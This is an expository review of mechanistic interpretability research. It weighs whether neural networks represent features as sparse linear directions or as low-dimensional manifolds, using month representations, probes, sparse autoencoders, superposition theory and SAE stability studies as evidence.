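# How neural networks represent learned algorithms: low-dimensional manifolds and sparse linear directions

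## Directions, manifolds and how activations are read

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and transforms that list many times. Researchers call the numbers activations and treat each list as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The network learns how to transform these vectors through training, which adjusts its parameters, or weights, until the outputs are good. People then have to work out which algorithm it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this, but they disagree about how networks represent the quantities they compute with. Some think each activation vector is the sum of a few directions from a very large fixed set, where each direction represents one property of the input. Others think many properties lie along low-dimensional curves or surfaces, and that the network computes by rotating and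 comparing positions on them.

The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the usual methods can give the same result in both cases. The twelve months of the year are a simple example of how this happens.

### The residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe that vector, the residual stream, as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding $e$, a fixed vector for each entry in the vocabulary, and every layer adds its output:

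$$x = e + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L$$

Attention layers carry information from one position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Both kinds of layer read the residual stream through a linear map, apply a nonlinear operation, and add the result back through a second linear map. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

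Because every access is linear, rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged. No individual coordinate is therefore special, and researchers have to find the meaningful directions themselves. Layers can also avoid interfering with each other by writing to different parts of the space. A single attention head, for example, often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that earlier layers in language models write features into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read.

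### Features, subspaces and manifolds

As a working definition, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the month a sentence mentions or the number of characters so far in a line. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the nature of features as one of the field's most significant open questions.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature more exactly as a set of possible values together with a distance between any two of them. "Mentions the Eiffel Tower" has a single value, either present or absent. The years of the twentieth century form an interval, and the days of the year form a circle, since 31 December is next to 1 January. They hypothesize that the network maps values to activations continuously and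 one-to-one. If so, the shape in activation space has the same topology as the feature: a curve for an interval, a loop for a circle, and separate points for separate values.

Three geometric objects come up often. A feature direction is a fixed vector $d$. The activation contains a multiple of it, $z\,d$, where $z$ is the strength of the feature. A flat subspace is the set of all sums of multiples of a few fixed vectors, so two vectors that are not on the same line give a plane. A feature manifold is a curved set inside such a subspace, and the feature's value varies continuously along it.

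The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and the embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. These are 1 and 2 for a circle, and 1 and 3 for a helix. This literature uses the word "manifold" more loosely than mathematics does. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit that they use the word partly by convention and partly in hope, and that whether real activations meet the strict definition is an open problem.

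### Twelve months, three ways

Number the months 1 to 12 and suppose a network stores them in one of these arrangements.

| | Line | Twelve directions | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for month $m$ | $m\,v$ | $e_m$, at right angles to the other eleven | $\cos(30°m)\,u + \sin(30°m)\,w$ |
| Dimensions needed | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Distance from June to July | 1 | 1.41 | 0.52 |
| Distance from December to January | 11 | 1.41 | 0.52 |
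| "Next month" | add $v$ (fails after December) | exchange $e_m$ for $e_{m+1}$ | rotate by 30° |

(Here $v$, $u$, $w$ and the $e_m$ are vectors of length one, with $u$ and $w$ at right angles.)

The line keeps the months in order but puts December and January at opposite ends. With twelve directions, every pair of months is equally far apart, so the geometry doesn't show that June is closer to July than to November. On the circle, "next month" is a rotation by 30 degrees, "four months later" is a rotation by 120 degrees, and twelve steps lead back to the start.

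Real models show the third arrangement. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found months in calendar order around a circle in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The twelve points sit at the corners of a dodecagon, with nothing between them. This is weaker evidence than a filled-in curve would be, because twelve points have no meaningful intrinsic dimension until someone shows that intermediate values fall between them.

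### Principal component analysis

The simplest way to look at a set of activation vectors is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The vectors can then be plotted along the first two or three of these directions.

In the toy case, PCA distinguishes the arrangements by how the variance is spread across components. One component accounts for all the variance on the line, and two account for half each on the circle. Twelve separate directions give eleven equal components, so any two-dimensional plot is an arbitrary projection.

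Actual activations are messier. Engels and colleagues usually see the circle on the second and third principal components, because the first tracks how strongly the feature is present, and they suggest that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone. Modell and colleagues plotted the same kind of data from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that the months also rise and fall along the third component, which a two-dimensional plot hides. PCA also cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, which is a serious limit if networks store more features than that.

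### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a feature from activations. For a yes-or-no feature, it computes a score $p\cdot x$, where $p$ is a learned vector and $x$ is the activation vector, and predicts yes if the score exceeds a threshold.

Take the circle and ask for June, with June's own vector as $p$. June scores 1. May and July, 30 degrees away, score $\cos 30° = 0.866$; April and August score 0.5, and the scores fall until December, on the far side, gets −1. Any threshold between 0.866 and 1 isolates June. By symmetry the same works for every month, so a researcher who trains twelve probes gets twelve perfect ones, each with its own vector $p$, from a plane that has room for only two independent directions. (The trick assumes that all the months lie at about the same distance from the centre. A May vector 20% longer than June's scores 1.04 and passes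 for June.)

On the circle, the vectors for other months can add up to a multiple of any month's vector. For example, the vectors for May and July sum to 1.73 times the vector for June. With twelve separate directions, where $e_6$ represents only June, the same sum would mean that May and July are both present and June is not.

On the line, scores rise or fall steadily with $m$, so a threshold can only split the calendar into earlier and later months. A threshold just below June also includes July through December, and no single threshold isolates June. The June probe is therefore evidence against the line, but it does not distinguish the circle from the twelve directions.

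Looking for a circle directly has the same problem. Engels and colleagues use a circular probe, which has two outputs and is trained to match $\cos(2\pi m/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi m/12)$ for month $m$. The probe succeeds if the months lie on a circle, but it also succeeds if they have twelve separate directions, because a linear map can then send each month to any values, including those of a circle. (Engels and colleagues fit the probe only to the top five principal components to avoid overfitting, which should also make a spurious circle harder to find.) A successful probe shows that a linear map can recover the information, but does not establish the shape of the representation. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah makes the related point in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that probing for one property fixed in advance will find a direction for it even when the underlying feature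 has several dimensions.

A probe for months with 31 days can help distinguish a flat circle from twelve separate directions. On a flat circle the probe must fail, because a threshold always cuts off one unbroken arc and the 31-day months are scattered around the year. If each month has its own direction, the probe can simply add up the vectors for the seven 31-day months.

This is also a reason why a network might bend the circle out of its plane. Modell and colleagues argue that extra dimensions let the next layer compute more functions with a linear map. For a quantity on an interval, a curve that winds through $p+2$ dimensions makes every polynomial up to degree $p$ linearly readable. Crowding is another reason to bend the circle. Olah notes that neighbouring points on a feature manifold are nearly parallel. With 365 days on a flat circle, the cosine between one day and the next is 0.99985,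 which leaves almost no room for a threshold to separate them. Bending moves neighbouring points further apart while the intrinsic dimension stays at 1.

If the loop bends enough, all twelve months lie at right angles to one another, and the loop passes through twelve separate directions. The same points can therefore be described both as a manifold and as a set of directions. The two descriptions differ in whether the network uses the positions between months.

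A second weakness of probes is that they detect only correlation. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are nearly orthogonal. It can work because only a few features are active on any one input, which keeps the interference between them small.

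If networks do this, a tool for taking activations apart has to find more directions than dimensions, and without labels. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common attempt. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector $x$ from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions $d_i$. Bhalla and colleagues give the standard objective, here with the customary bias $b$ written out:

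$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

The encoder, $W$ and $b$, computes a score for every dictionary entry. The ReLU function sets negative scores to zero, so each entry is either inactive or has a positive score. The decoder multiplies each score by its entry's direction, which has length one, and adds the results. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises having many entries active at once. $R$ might count the non-zero scores or use a smoother substitute for that count, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Some designs instead cap the number of active entries. Researchers call an entry a latent because "feature" has too many meanings and because a latent may or may not match anything the network uses.

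If the months lie on a circle, two SAE latents are too few to cover the plane, because scores cannot be negative. Four latents could cover it by pointing along the positive and negative halves of two axes, but most months would then need two latents on at once. Twelve latents, one per month, rebuild the circle with only one on at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Engels and colleagues argue more generally that an SAE is likely to spread many latents over a two-dimensional feature instead of spanning it with two. This is called tiling, and each latent is active on one stretch of the manifold.

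The resulting list, a January latent, a February latent and so on, is the same one that twelve separate directions would have produced, except that neighbours are 30 degrees apart instead of 90. To show which latents cover which part of a real ring of months, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) keeps latents that fire on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of background tokens, then colours each point by the latent that contributes most to it.

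### The intervention

To find out whether the network uses a representation, researchers change it during a run and watch the output. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the change in a form that covers lines, planes and larger subspaces alike. Let $h$ be the activation on the original prompt, $h'$ the activation on another prompt, and let the columns of $R$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace under test. Then

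$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R\,(R^\top h' - R^\top h)$$

removes what $h$ holds in the subspace, puts in what $h'$ holds there, and leaves everything else alone. Engels and colleagues use a variant on prompts such as "Four months from January is". They set the point on the circle to another month's position, and replace the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, in case the model keeps a second copy of the month elsewhere. If the circle matters, moving January to April should change the answer from May to August.

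Interventions can distinguish between arrangements of the months that a probe for June cannot. One such intervention inserts the average of the December and February vectors. If the months lie on a line, the average falls at $(12+2)/2 = 7$, which is July. If they lie on a circle, it points at January. If each month has its own direction, the average is half December and half February, and a sensible guess is that the model splits its output between the two.

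Knowing that a model uses a circle is not enough to tell which algorithm it runs on that circle. Feucht and colleagues find that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that represents months on a circle, works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base 10 and then converting 14 to February, although rotating around the circle would give the same answer.

### The question in three parts

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Olah points out that its usual wording combines two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly, meaning that the vectors of features present together add and a stronger feature has a longer vector. The remaining dispute is therefore narrower than whether representations are linear. A feature represented as a circle can satisfy the second claim without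 the first. Bhalla and colleagues accordingly write the activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds, with fixed directions as the special case in which every manifold is a ray.

The first question is which description fits a given set of activations, and the answer may well vary. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such claims are well defined only for a specified model, place in the network, definition of the feature and dataset. The second question is how to test whether a description fits, because a good probe score and a tidy list of latents are compatible with more than one shape. The third is how such representations arise in training.

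Papers on training also use "manifold" for the path that a network's weights follow as it learns, or for a low-dimensional surface that such paths stay close to. A point on a weight trajectory is an entire network at one moment of training, whereas a point on a feature manifold is one network's activation on one input. We therefore can't infer anything about feature manifolds just from finding that weight trajectories are low-dimensional.

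## The case for sparse linear directions

People who hold the sparse view treat an activation vector as a short description of the input, written as a sum of directions. For a text $x$, with $f(x)$ the vector of $d$ activations that the network computes from it, they write

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M = A\,z(x)$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its strength in the text $x$. The number of features $M$ is much larger than $d$, but for any one text almost every $z_i(x)$ is zero. In a recipe for hash browns, $z_i(x)$ is nonzero for potatoes, frying, instructions and perhaps a few dozen other features, but zero for jazz and trade tariffs.

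### From word analogies to sparse autoencoders

The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that simple arithmetic could capture relationships between the vectors a recurrent language model assigned to words. For example, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as it would be if one direction represented gender. But the pattern was inconsistent. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

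A direction for gender doesn't tell us how many such directions a network can hold. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and others at Anthropic, took up that question, and the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread quickly afterwards. Lee and colleagues count 2 new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. (Many papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and never test it, so the count is a measure of popularity.)

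Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers look for these directions without labeled data. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found interpretable latents, such as one for words beginning with "w". A year later, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased its activation, the model wrote more about the bridge. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is better evidence than a good probe score.

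### How sparse features share dimensions

The toy model of 2022 squeezes a list of feature strengths $z$ into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$, then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wz, \qquad \hat{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network can either store only the first feature, with $W = [1, 0]$, or store both in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$, so that $h = z_1 - z_2$. In the second case, $h$ is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is, and the ReLU recovers whichever is present. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both.

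Suppose each feature has strength 1 and appears independently in 1% of inputs, and the bias $b$ is zero. Dropping the second feature gives a squared error of 1 on the 1% of inputs that contain it, or 0.01 on average. Storing both gives a squared error of 2, but only on the 0.01% of inputs that contain both, or 0.0002 on average. If each feature appeared in half of all inputs, the two options would have the same average error. So superposition gives a lower error when features are rare, and its relative advantage grows as they become rarer.

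*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) returns to this model with $n$ equally important features and $m$ dimensions, and sorts the solutions by how many features they represent. Solutions that represent up to $m$ features can keep the directions at right angles. Those that represent more than $m$ but fewer than $n$ must have overlapping directions and still leave some features out. The remaining solutions represent all $n$ features.

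Using opposite directions fits only two features per dimension. Large spaces can hold many more, because random directions in them are nearly orthogonal. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, about 0.016. Suppose 64 features are active at strength 1, and a probe measures a different feature along that feature's own direction. Each active feature adds an error of about 0.016 with a random sign, so the total error is typically about $\sqrt{64} \times 0.016 = 0.125$. A feature that is present gives a reading near 1. A threshold of 0.5 is four standard deviations above the noise, but with a million features, around 30 absent ones would still cross it on any given input.

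The errors also needn't have random signs. If all 64 had the same sign, they would add up to 1, as much as a real feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions are enough to rule this out for every combination of $K$ active features. The number depends on how the next stage reads the features.

If it may use any method at all, a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, applies:

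$$d = O\!\left(K \log \frac{M}{K}\right)$$

With that many dimensions, there is a matrix $A$ that allows $z$ to be recovered exactly from $f(x) = Az$. One searches all the lists $z'$ that satisfy $Az' = f(x)$ for the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This search is non-linear, and it isn't obvious that a single transformer layer can carry it out.

If a single linear probe must read each feature, the required dimension $d$ grows to about $K^2 \log M$. The errors from $K$ interfering features can all have the same sign, so each feature may contribute at most $\varepsilon/K$ to keep the total error below $\varepsilon$. The largest cosine among $M$ random directions is roughly $\sqrt{\log M / d}$, and setting that equal to $\varepsilon/K$ gives $d$ proportional to $K^2 \log M$. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of directions does much better, and that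 turning the probe into an ordinary neuron by adding a bias and an activation function hardly helps.

For a million features with 64 active, the first expression comes to about 620 and the second to about 57,000, both without their constants. A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions falls between them, so it could plausibly store that many features, but there is no guarantee that a neuron will read each one correctly in every combination. Either fewer features are active at once, or networks make errors on some combinations. The main theoretical support for superposition is that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions as long as few are active, because $M$ appears only inside a logarithm in both formulas.

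Garg and colleagues note that the probe for one feature has to be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features, but the directions themselves may be strongly correlated if the probes compensate. In SAE results, the angle between two learned directions is therefore weak evidence about whether their features can be told apart.

An SAE recovers the features with a one-step approximation of the sparse search. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives this from dictionary learning, the older problem of finding both $A$ and $z$ from examples. The usual solver starts with $z = 0$ and improves it over many steps. Stopping after the first step and replacing the solver's fixed matrices with trained ones gives a linear map followed by a threshold, which is the SAE encoder. Depending on the sparsity penalty, the threshold can be a ReLU or TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest scores.

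Zhu and colleagues think SAEs should allow negative scores. Male and female are two ends of one axis, but a standard SAE has to use two latents to represent both, or miss one of them. Their variant keeps the scores with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative, and they show a single latent that has a positive score for "man" and a negative score for "woman".

### The theory of atomic features

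The directions can fit in the activation space and still be the wrong description of the network. If many different dictionaries reproduce the same activations equally well, there is little reason to treat any one of them as the network's own. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for the sparse view, arguing that under suitable conditions only one dictionary fits.

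They assume that $f(x) = Az(x)$ holds exactly, with at most $K$ features active and no negative strengths. They also assume that small sets of directions never come close to cancelling: for some constant $\gamma > 0$, $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The factor of 2 is there because if two different lists of $K$ features gave the same activation, their difference would have at most $2K$ non-zero entries and would cancel. The condition rules that out, so each activation has only one valid list. (It also rules out the toy model's trick of storing two features in exactly opposite directions.)

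Peng and colleagues' first theorem compares $A$ with any alternative dictionary that meets the same conditions and reproduces every activation exactly. No alternative can describe every input with fewer than $K$ directions. An alternative with fewer than $M$ directions in total must use at least $2K$ of them on some input. An alternative with exactly $M$ directions and at most $K$ active on each input is $A$ with its directions in a different order. They call the features in $A$ atomic.

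They explain the idea with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree next to a pavement every day might invent one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, they would need that word plus another for "no pavement", which is no shorter than having separate words for trees and pavements. Because the two sometimes appear apart, a vocabulary that must have few words and keep descriptions short ends up with the separate words.

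The theorem requires extremely varied inputs. Every set of $K$ features must occur together, however absurd the combination, and the activations for each set must not fit into finitely many smaller subspaces. No finite collection of texts satisfies this when $K$ is above 1, since each activation vector lies on a line. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised language. It also doesn't show that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the hypothesis it follows from.

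Their second theorem, the recovery principle, leads to experiments. Real SAEs have far fewer latents than there are atoms, and they only approximate the activations. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active. For an SAE with $m$ latents, let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. The SAE recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Put less formally, an undersized SAE finds the most common atoms first, and a bigger one finds more of them. This requires the SAE to allow exactly $K$ active latents and to come within a constant factor of the best possible loss. Each atom must also sometimes appear without any given other atom, because nothing could separate two that always came together.

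If atom $i$ appears with a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the guarantee covers only about the first $\sqrt{m}$ atoms, up to a constant factor. For an SAE with 4,096 latents, that is on the order of 64 atoms. Peng and colleagues find much better recovery in simulations. With 4,096 artificial atoms in 512 dimensions, eight of them active at a time, over 93% of the latents at each SAE size had activation patterns that matched those of a latent in every larger SAE.

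The principle has three consequences that we can check without knowing the atoms. Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. SAEs trained on different datasets should share latents for whatever the datasets have in common. A large enough SAE should contain both broad features and the narrower features within them.

Peng and colleagues tested all three on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector so that a program can compare texts. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, doubling the size each time. The smallest SAEs allowed 32 active latents and the largest 128. Two latents count as a match if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7, and each latent can have only one match.

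In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. If latents must match in which texts activate them, the figures are 59.7% and 66.4%. Latents that fire on more texts were more likely to persist, as the principle implies. Most latents also persisted when sparsity was changed so that the 4,096-latent SAEs allowed 128 active latents from the start (58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron).

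For the second test, they trained 16,384-latent SAEs on five different mixtures of data, including one built from Wikipedia datasets and one without them. For any two mixtures, between 26% and 59% of latents had a match. For PCA directions from the same data, the match rate was at most 15% and typically about 1%. PCA is a weak baseline, because components with nearly equal variance can rotate into one another after a small change in the data. Still, two random directions in 3,072 dimensions essentially never reach a cosine of 0.7, so the agreement between the SAEs can't be luck.

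### Seeds, splitting and absorption

These results go against what many researchers had come to believe about SAEs, based largely on *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). In that paper, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random initial weights. Two runs of a 131,072-latent SAE on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two runs of a 32,768-latent SAE on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run.

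Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so any single run misses features that a person would recognise. The overlap between runs also shrank as the SAEs grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide activation space, but that its latents shouldn't be taken as the full list of features the model uses.

Feature splitting and absorption both cast doubt on the idea that SAEs find basic units. In splitting, one broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrow latents in a larger one. If larger SAEs keep breaking features into smaller ones, it's hard to say where the process ends. In absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose describe the standard example, in which an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion", and the first doesn't activate on "lion".

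Peng and colleagues accept the seed results and repeat them. The table shows their check on the Gemini embeddings, next to persistence across sizes.

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in a second run with a new seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

The percentage of latents that agree across seeds falls as dictionaries get larger, much as Paulo and Belrose found, but the number that agree keeps rising. This is consistent with the recovery principle, under which the set of common atoms grows and the rest of the dictionary is free to vary. However, the principle doesn't rule out any particular amount of disagreement.

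Peng and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation for splitting and absorption, which is that small SAEs learn molecules, single directions that mix several atoms. For example, there could be atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog", with "pet" active whenever "cat" or "dog" is. An SAE with only one latent for these atoms learns a blend, mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and the latent fires on all pets. With two latents, the best solution is to learn "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". Each input then needs only one active latent, but no latent fires on pets in general. With three latents, the SAE can learn each atom separately, so it again has a latent for pets in general.

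So a broad feature should disappear at medium sizes and return at large ones. Letter recovery in the Gemini SAEs follows this pattern. For each SAE size, Peng and colleagues picked the latent that best detected words starting with "a", then measured what fraction of words with particular two-letter beginnings it detected.

| Latents in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
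| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

They ran the same kind of test on continents and countries and on the biological classification of species. On average, the latents detected categories at every level best in the two largest SAEs. (For cities, the SAEs could detect the continent only when the input was a question such as "what continent is Lima in".)

It's less clear that size restored the letter feature, because the two largest SAEs also allowed 128 active latents, while the smaller ones allowed 32 or 64. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit for the smaller ones to 128, the dip disappeared. They take this to mean that splitting may come mostly from too tight a limit on active latents. The pets example predicts this too, since the solution with three atoms needs two active latents per input and the solution with two molecules needs one. But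 the theory is harder to disprove if either too few latents or too few active ones can explain a missing feature.

The evidence for molecules is also somewhat circular. To show that small SAEs learn mixtures, Peng and colleagues express the small SAEs' directions as sums of directions from the 131,072-latent SAE, which they use as stand-ins for atoms. But these stand-ins might themselves break up in an SAE ten times larger, and the analysis doesn't rule this out.

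### Beyond embedding models

The biggest gap in this case is that the evidence comes from embedding models. Unlike a residual stream, an embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer uses it. Stable latents can show that an embedding has a compact description, but not that any network computes with those latents. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the next thing to test.

The closest evidence so far comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on the residual stream at GPT-2's seventh layer, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. The stable group collapsed in a GPT-2 with random weights, so the stability comes from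 something the model learned.

The stable latents also matter more than the unstable ones. Unstable latents fire less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Deleting the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token. Someone who believes in atoms would hope for roughly this result, where every run finds the latents the model needs and only the less important ones vary.

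Other results from the same study fit less well. Longer training didn't remove the unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. If tight limits on active latents were the main reason SAEs fail to find atoms, loosening them should help, but raising the limit from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12% and cut the stable share from 62% to 50%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia. The recovery principle requires the limit to equal the true $K$, so even 32 may be too many for GPT-2 at this SAE size, but nobody has an independent estimate of $K$.

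The unstable latents have a structure of their own. Individually they don't reappear, but together they span nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues show how this could happen with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features have unrelated directions and 20 more all lie in one plane. SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly every time. A latent from the planar group reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, although the runs agreed much better on the subspace. Twenty directions in a plane break the rule against cancelling that the atomic theory starts from, because any three of them are linearly dependent. So the theory offers no guarantee here, and this is just the sort of region where a circle would sit. (The subspace in GPT-2 is far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension around 60% of the full space, so it isn't one circle.)

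The opposite worry about stable latents is that they may be tiles of a manifold. Peng and colleagues' work on dates comes close to an example. They fed the Gemini model all 366 dates of the year, picked out twelve latents for the months by inspection, and ran PCA on those twelve activation values alone. The curved shape of the original embeddings reappeared. They take this as proof that latents can produce manifolds simply by being active together in the right combinations. But the result could equally mean that the manifold was already there and the twelve latents tile it.

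Their main matching rule can't distinguish between these readings. Its cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. If one SAE tiles a flat circle with twelve latents at 30-degree intervals, and a second SAE does the same with shifted positions, each latent is within 15 degrees of a counterpart. All of them would count as matches, even though their positions are arbitrary.

Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which does better because it accepts a match only if neither latent has any other partner above 0.7. Latents spaced 30 degrees apart would always fail, since each would have at least three partners above that threshold. Applying the rule to the SAEs trained on different data only lowered the share of matches from 26–59% to 25–57%, so very few of the shared latents can be crowded tiles on a flat circle. The rule doesn't exclude tiles on a curve that bends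 through many dimensions, where neighbouring latents can be almost at right angles. Such latents would persist across sizes and datasets just as atoms would.

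## The case for low-dimensional manifolds

People who hold the manifold view would say that the curve is more fundamental than the SAE latents that lie along it. If an SAE finds twelve latents for the months, they treat them as pieces of a single loop and want to describe the loop. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most confident statement of this view. It compares shapes in activation space to data structures in a program, and argues that it would be very hard to work out how a laptop sorts a list without knowing how it stores the numbers. Its examples include loops for days and months, curves for years and for the number of characters in a line of text, smooth surfaces for colours in image models, and a manifold for the tree of life in a model of genomes.

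Goodfire's quarrel is with the one-dimensional form of the LRH, and much of the sparse view survives in the alternative.

### A sum of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues call their version an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on this input, $m_i$ is a point on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ places that point in activation space. For a text about March 1987, the points might include March on a loop of months, 1987 on a curve of years, and others for whatever else the text mentions.

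Now suppose that every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin in a fixed direction $a_i$. A point on it is just a strength $z_i \ge 0$, so $f_i(m_i) = z_i a_i$ and the sum becomes

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, a_i$$

which is the formula of the sparse view. A loop of months also has one coordinate, but that coordinate gives the month and leaves out how strongly the month is present. Modell and colleagues therefore write each term as a strength multiplied by a unit vector, and let the unit vector move as the feature's value changes.

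Superposition also applies to manifolds. Manifold $i$ lies in a $k_i$-dimensional subspace, and if the $k_i$ add up to more than the dimension of the activation space, the subspaces cannot all be orthogonal to one another. Engels and colleagues propose that they are nearly orthogonal, as single directions are in the original hypothesis.

Bhalla and colleagues want a model exact enough to prove theorems about. They don't claim that real networks satisfy their definition. Because a ray counts as a manifold, every sparse description is also an additive mixture of manifolds. The manifold view therefore differs from the sparse view only if some features can't be split into rays.

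### Features that cannot be split

Engels and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it separates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent for place names, while the directions for different dog breeds would never be active together if each text mentioned only one breed. All other multidimensional features are irreducible.

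A circle passes the test because its two coordinates are dependent however the axes are rotated, and because no straight line contains more than two of its points. For example, if one coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 1, the other must be 0.

Activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The separability index is the least information that one part gives about the other under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line or, in higher dimensions, a hyperplane. The band's half-width is a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from its centre. When each of the twelve toy months has its own direction, eleven have a June coordinate of exactly zero, so one band holds 92% of the points. When the months lie on a perfect circle, no band holds more than three of them, or 25%.

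To search for such features in GPT-2, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions into 1,000 clusters and rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time. They then gave two-dimensional projections of the result two scores, which they combined to rank the clusters. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, although the search didn't target calendar terms. But when they combined the scores differently, months fell to 105th, and they found few other interpretable features near the top. They don't know whether other such features are hard to interpret, have more than two dimensions, or don't exist.

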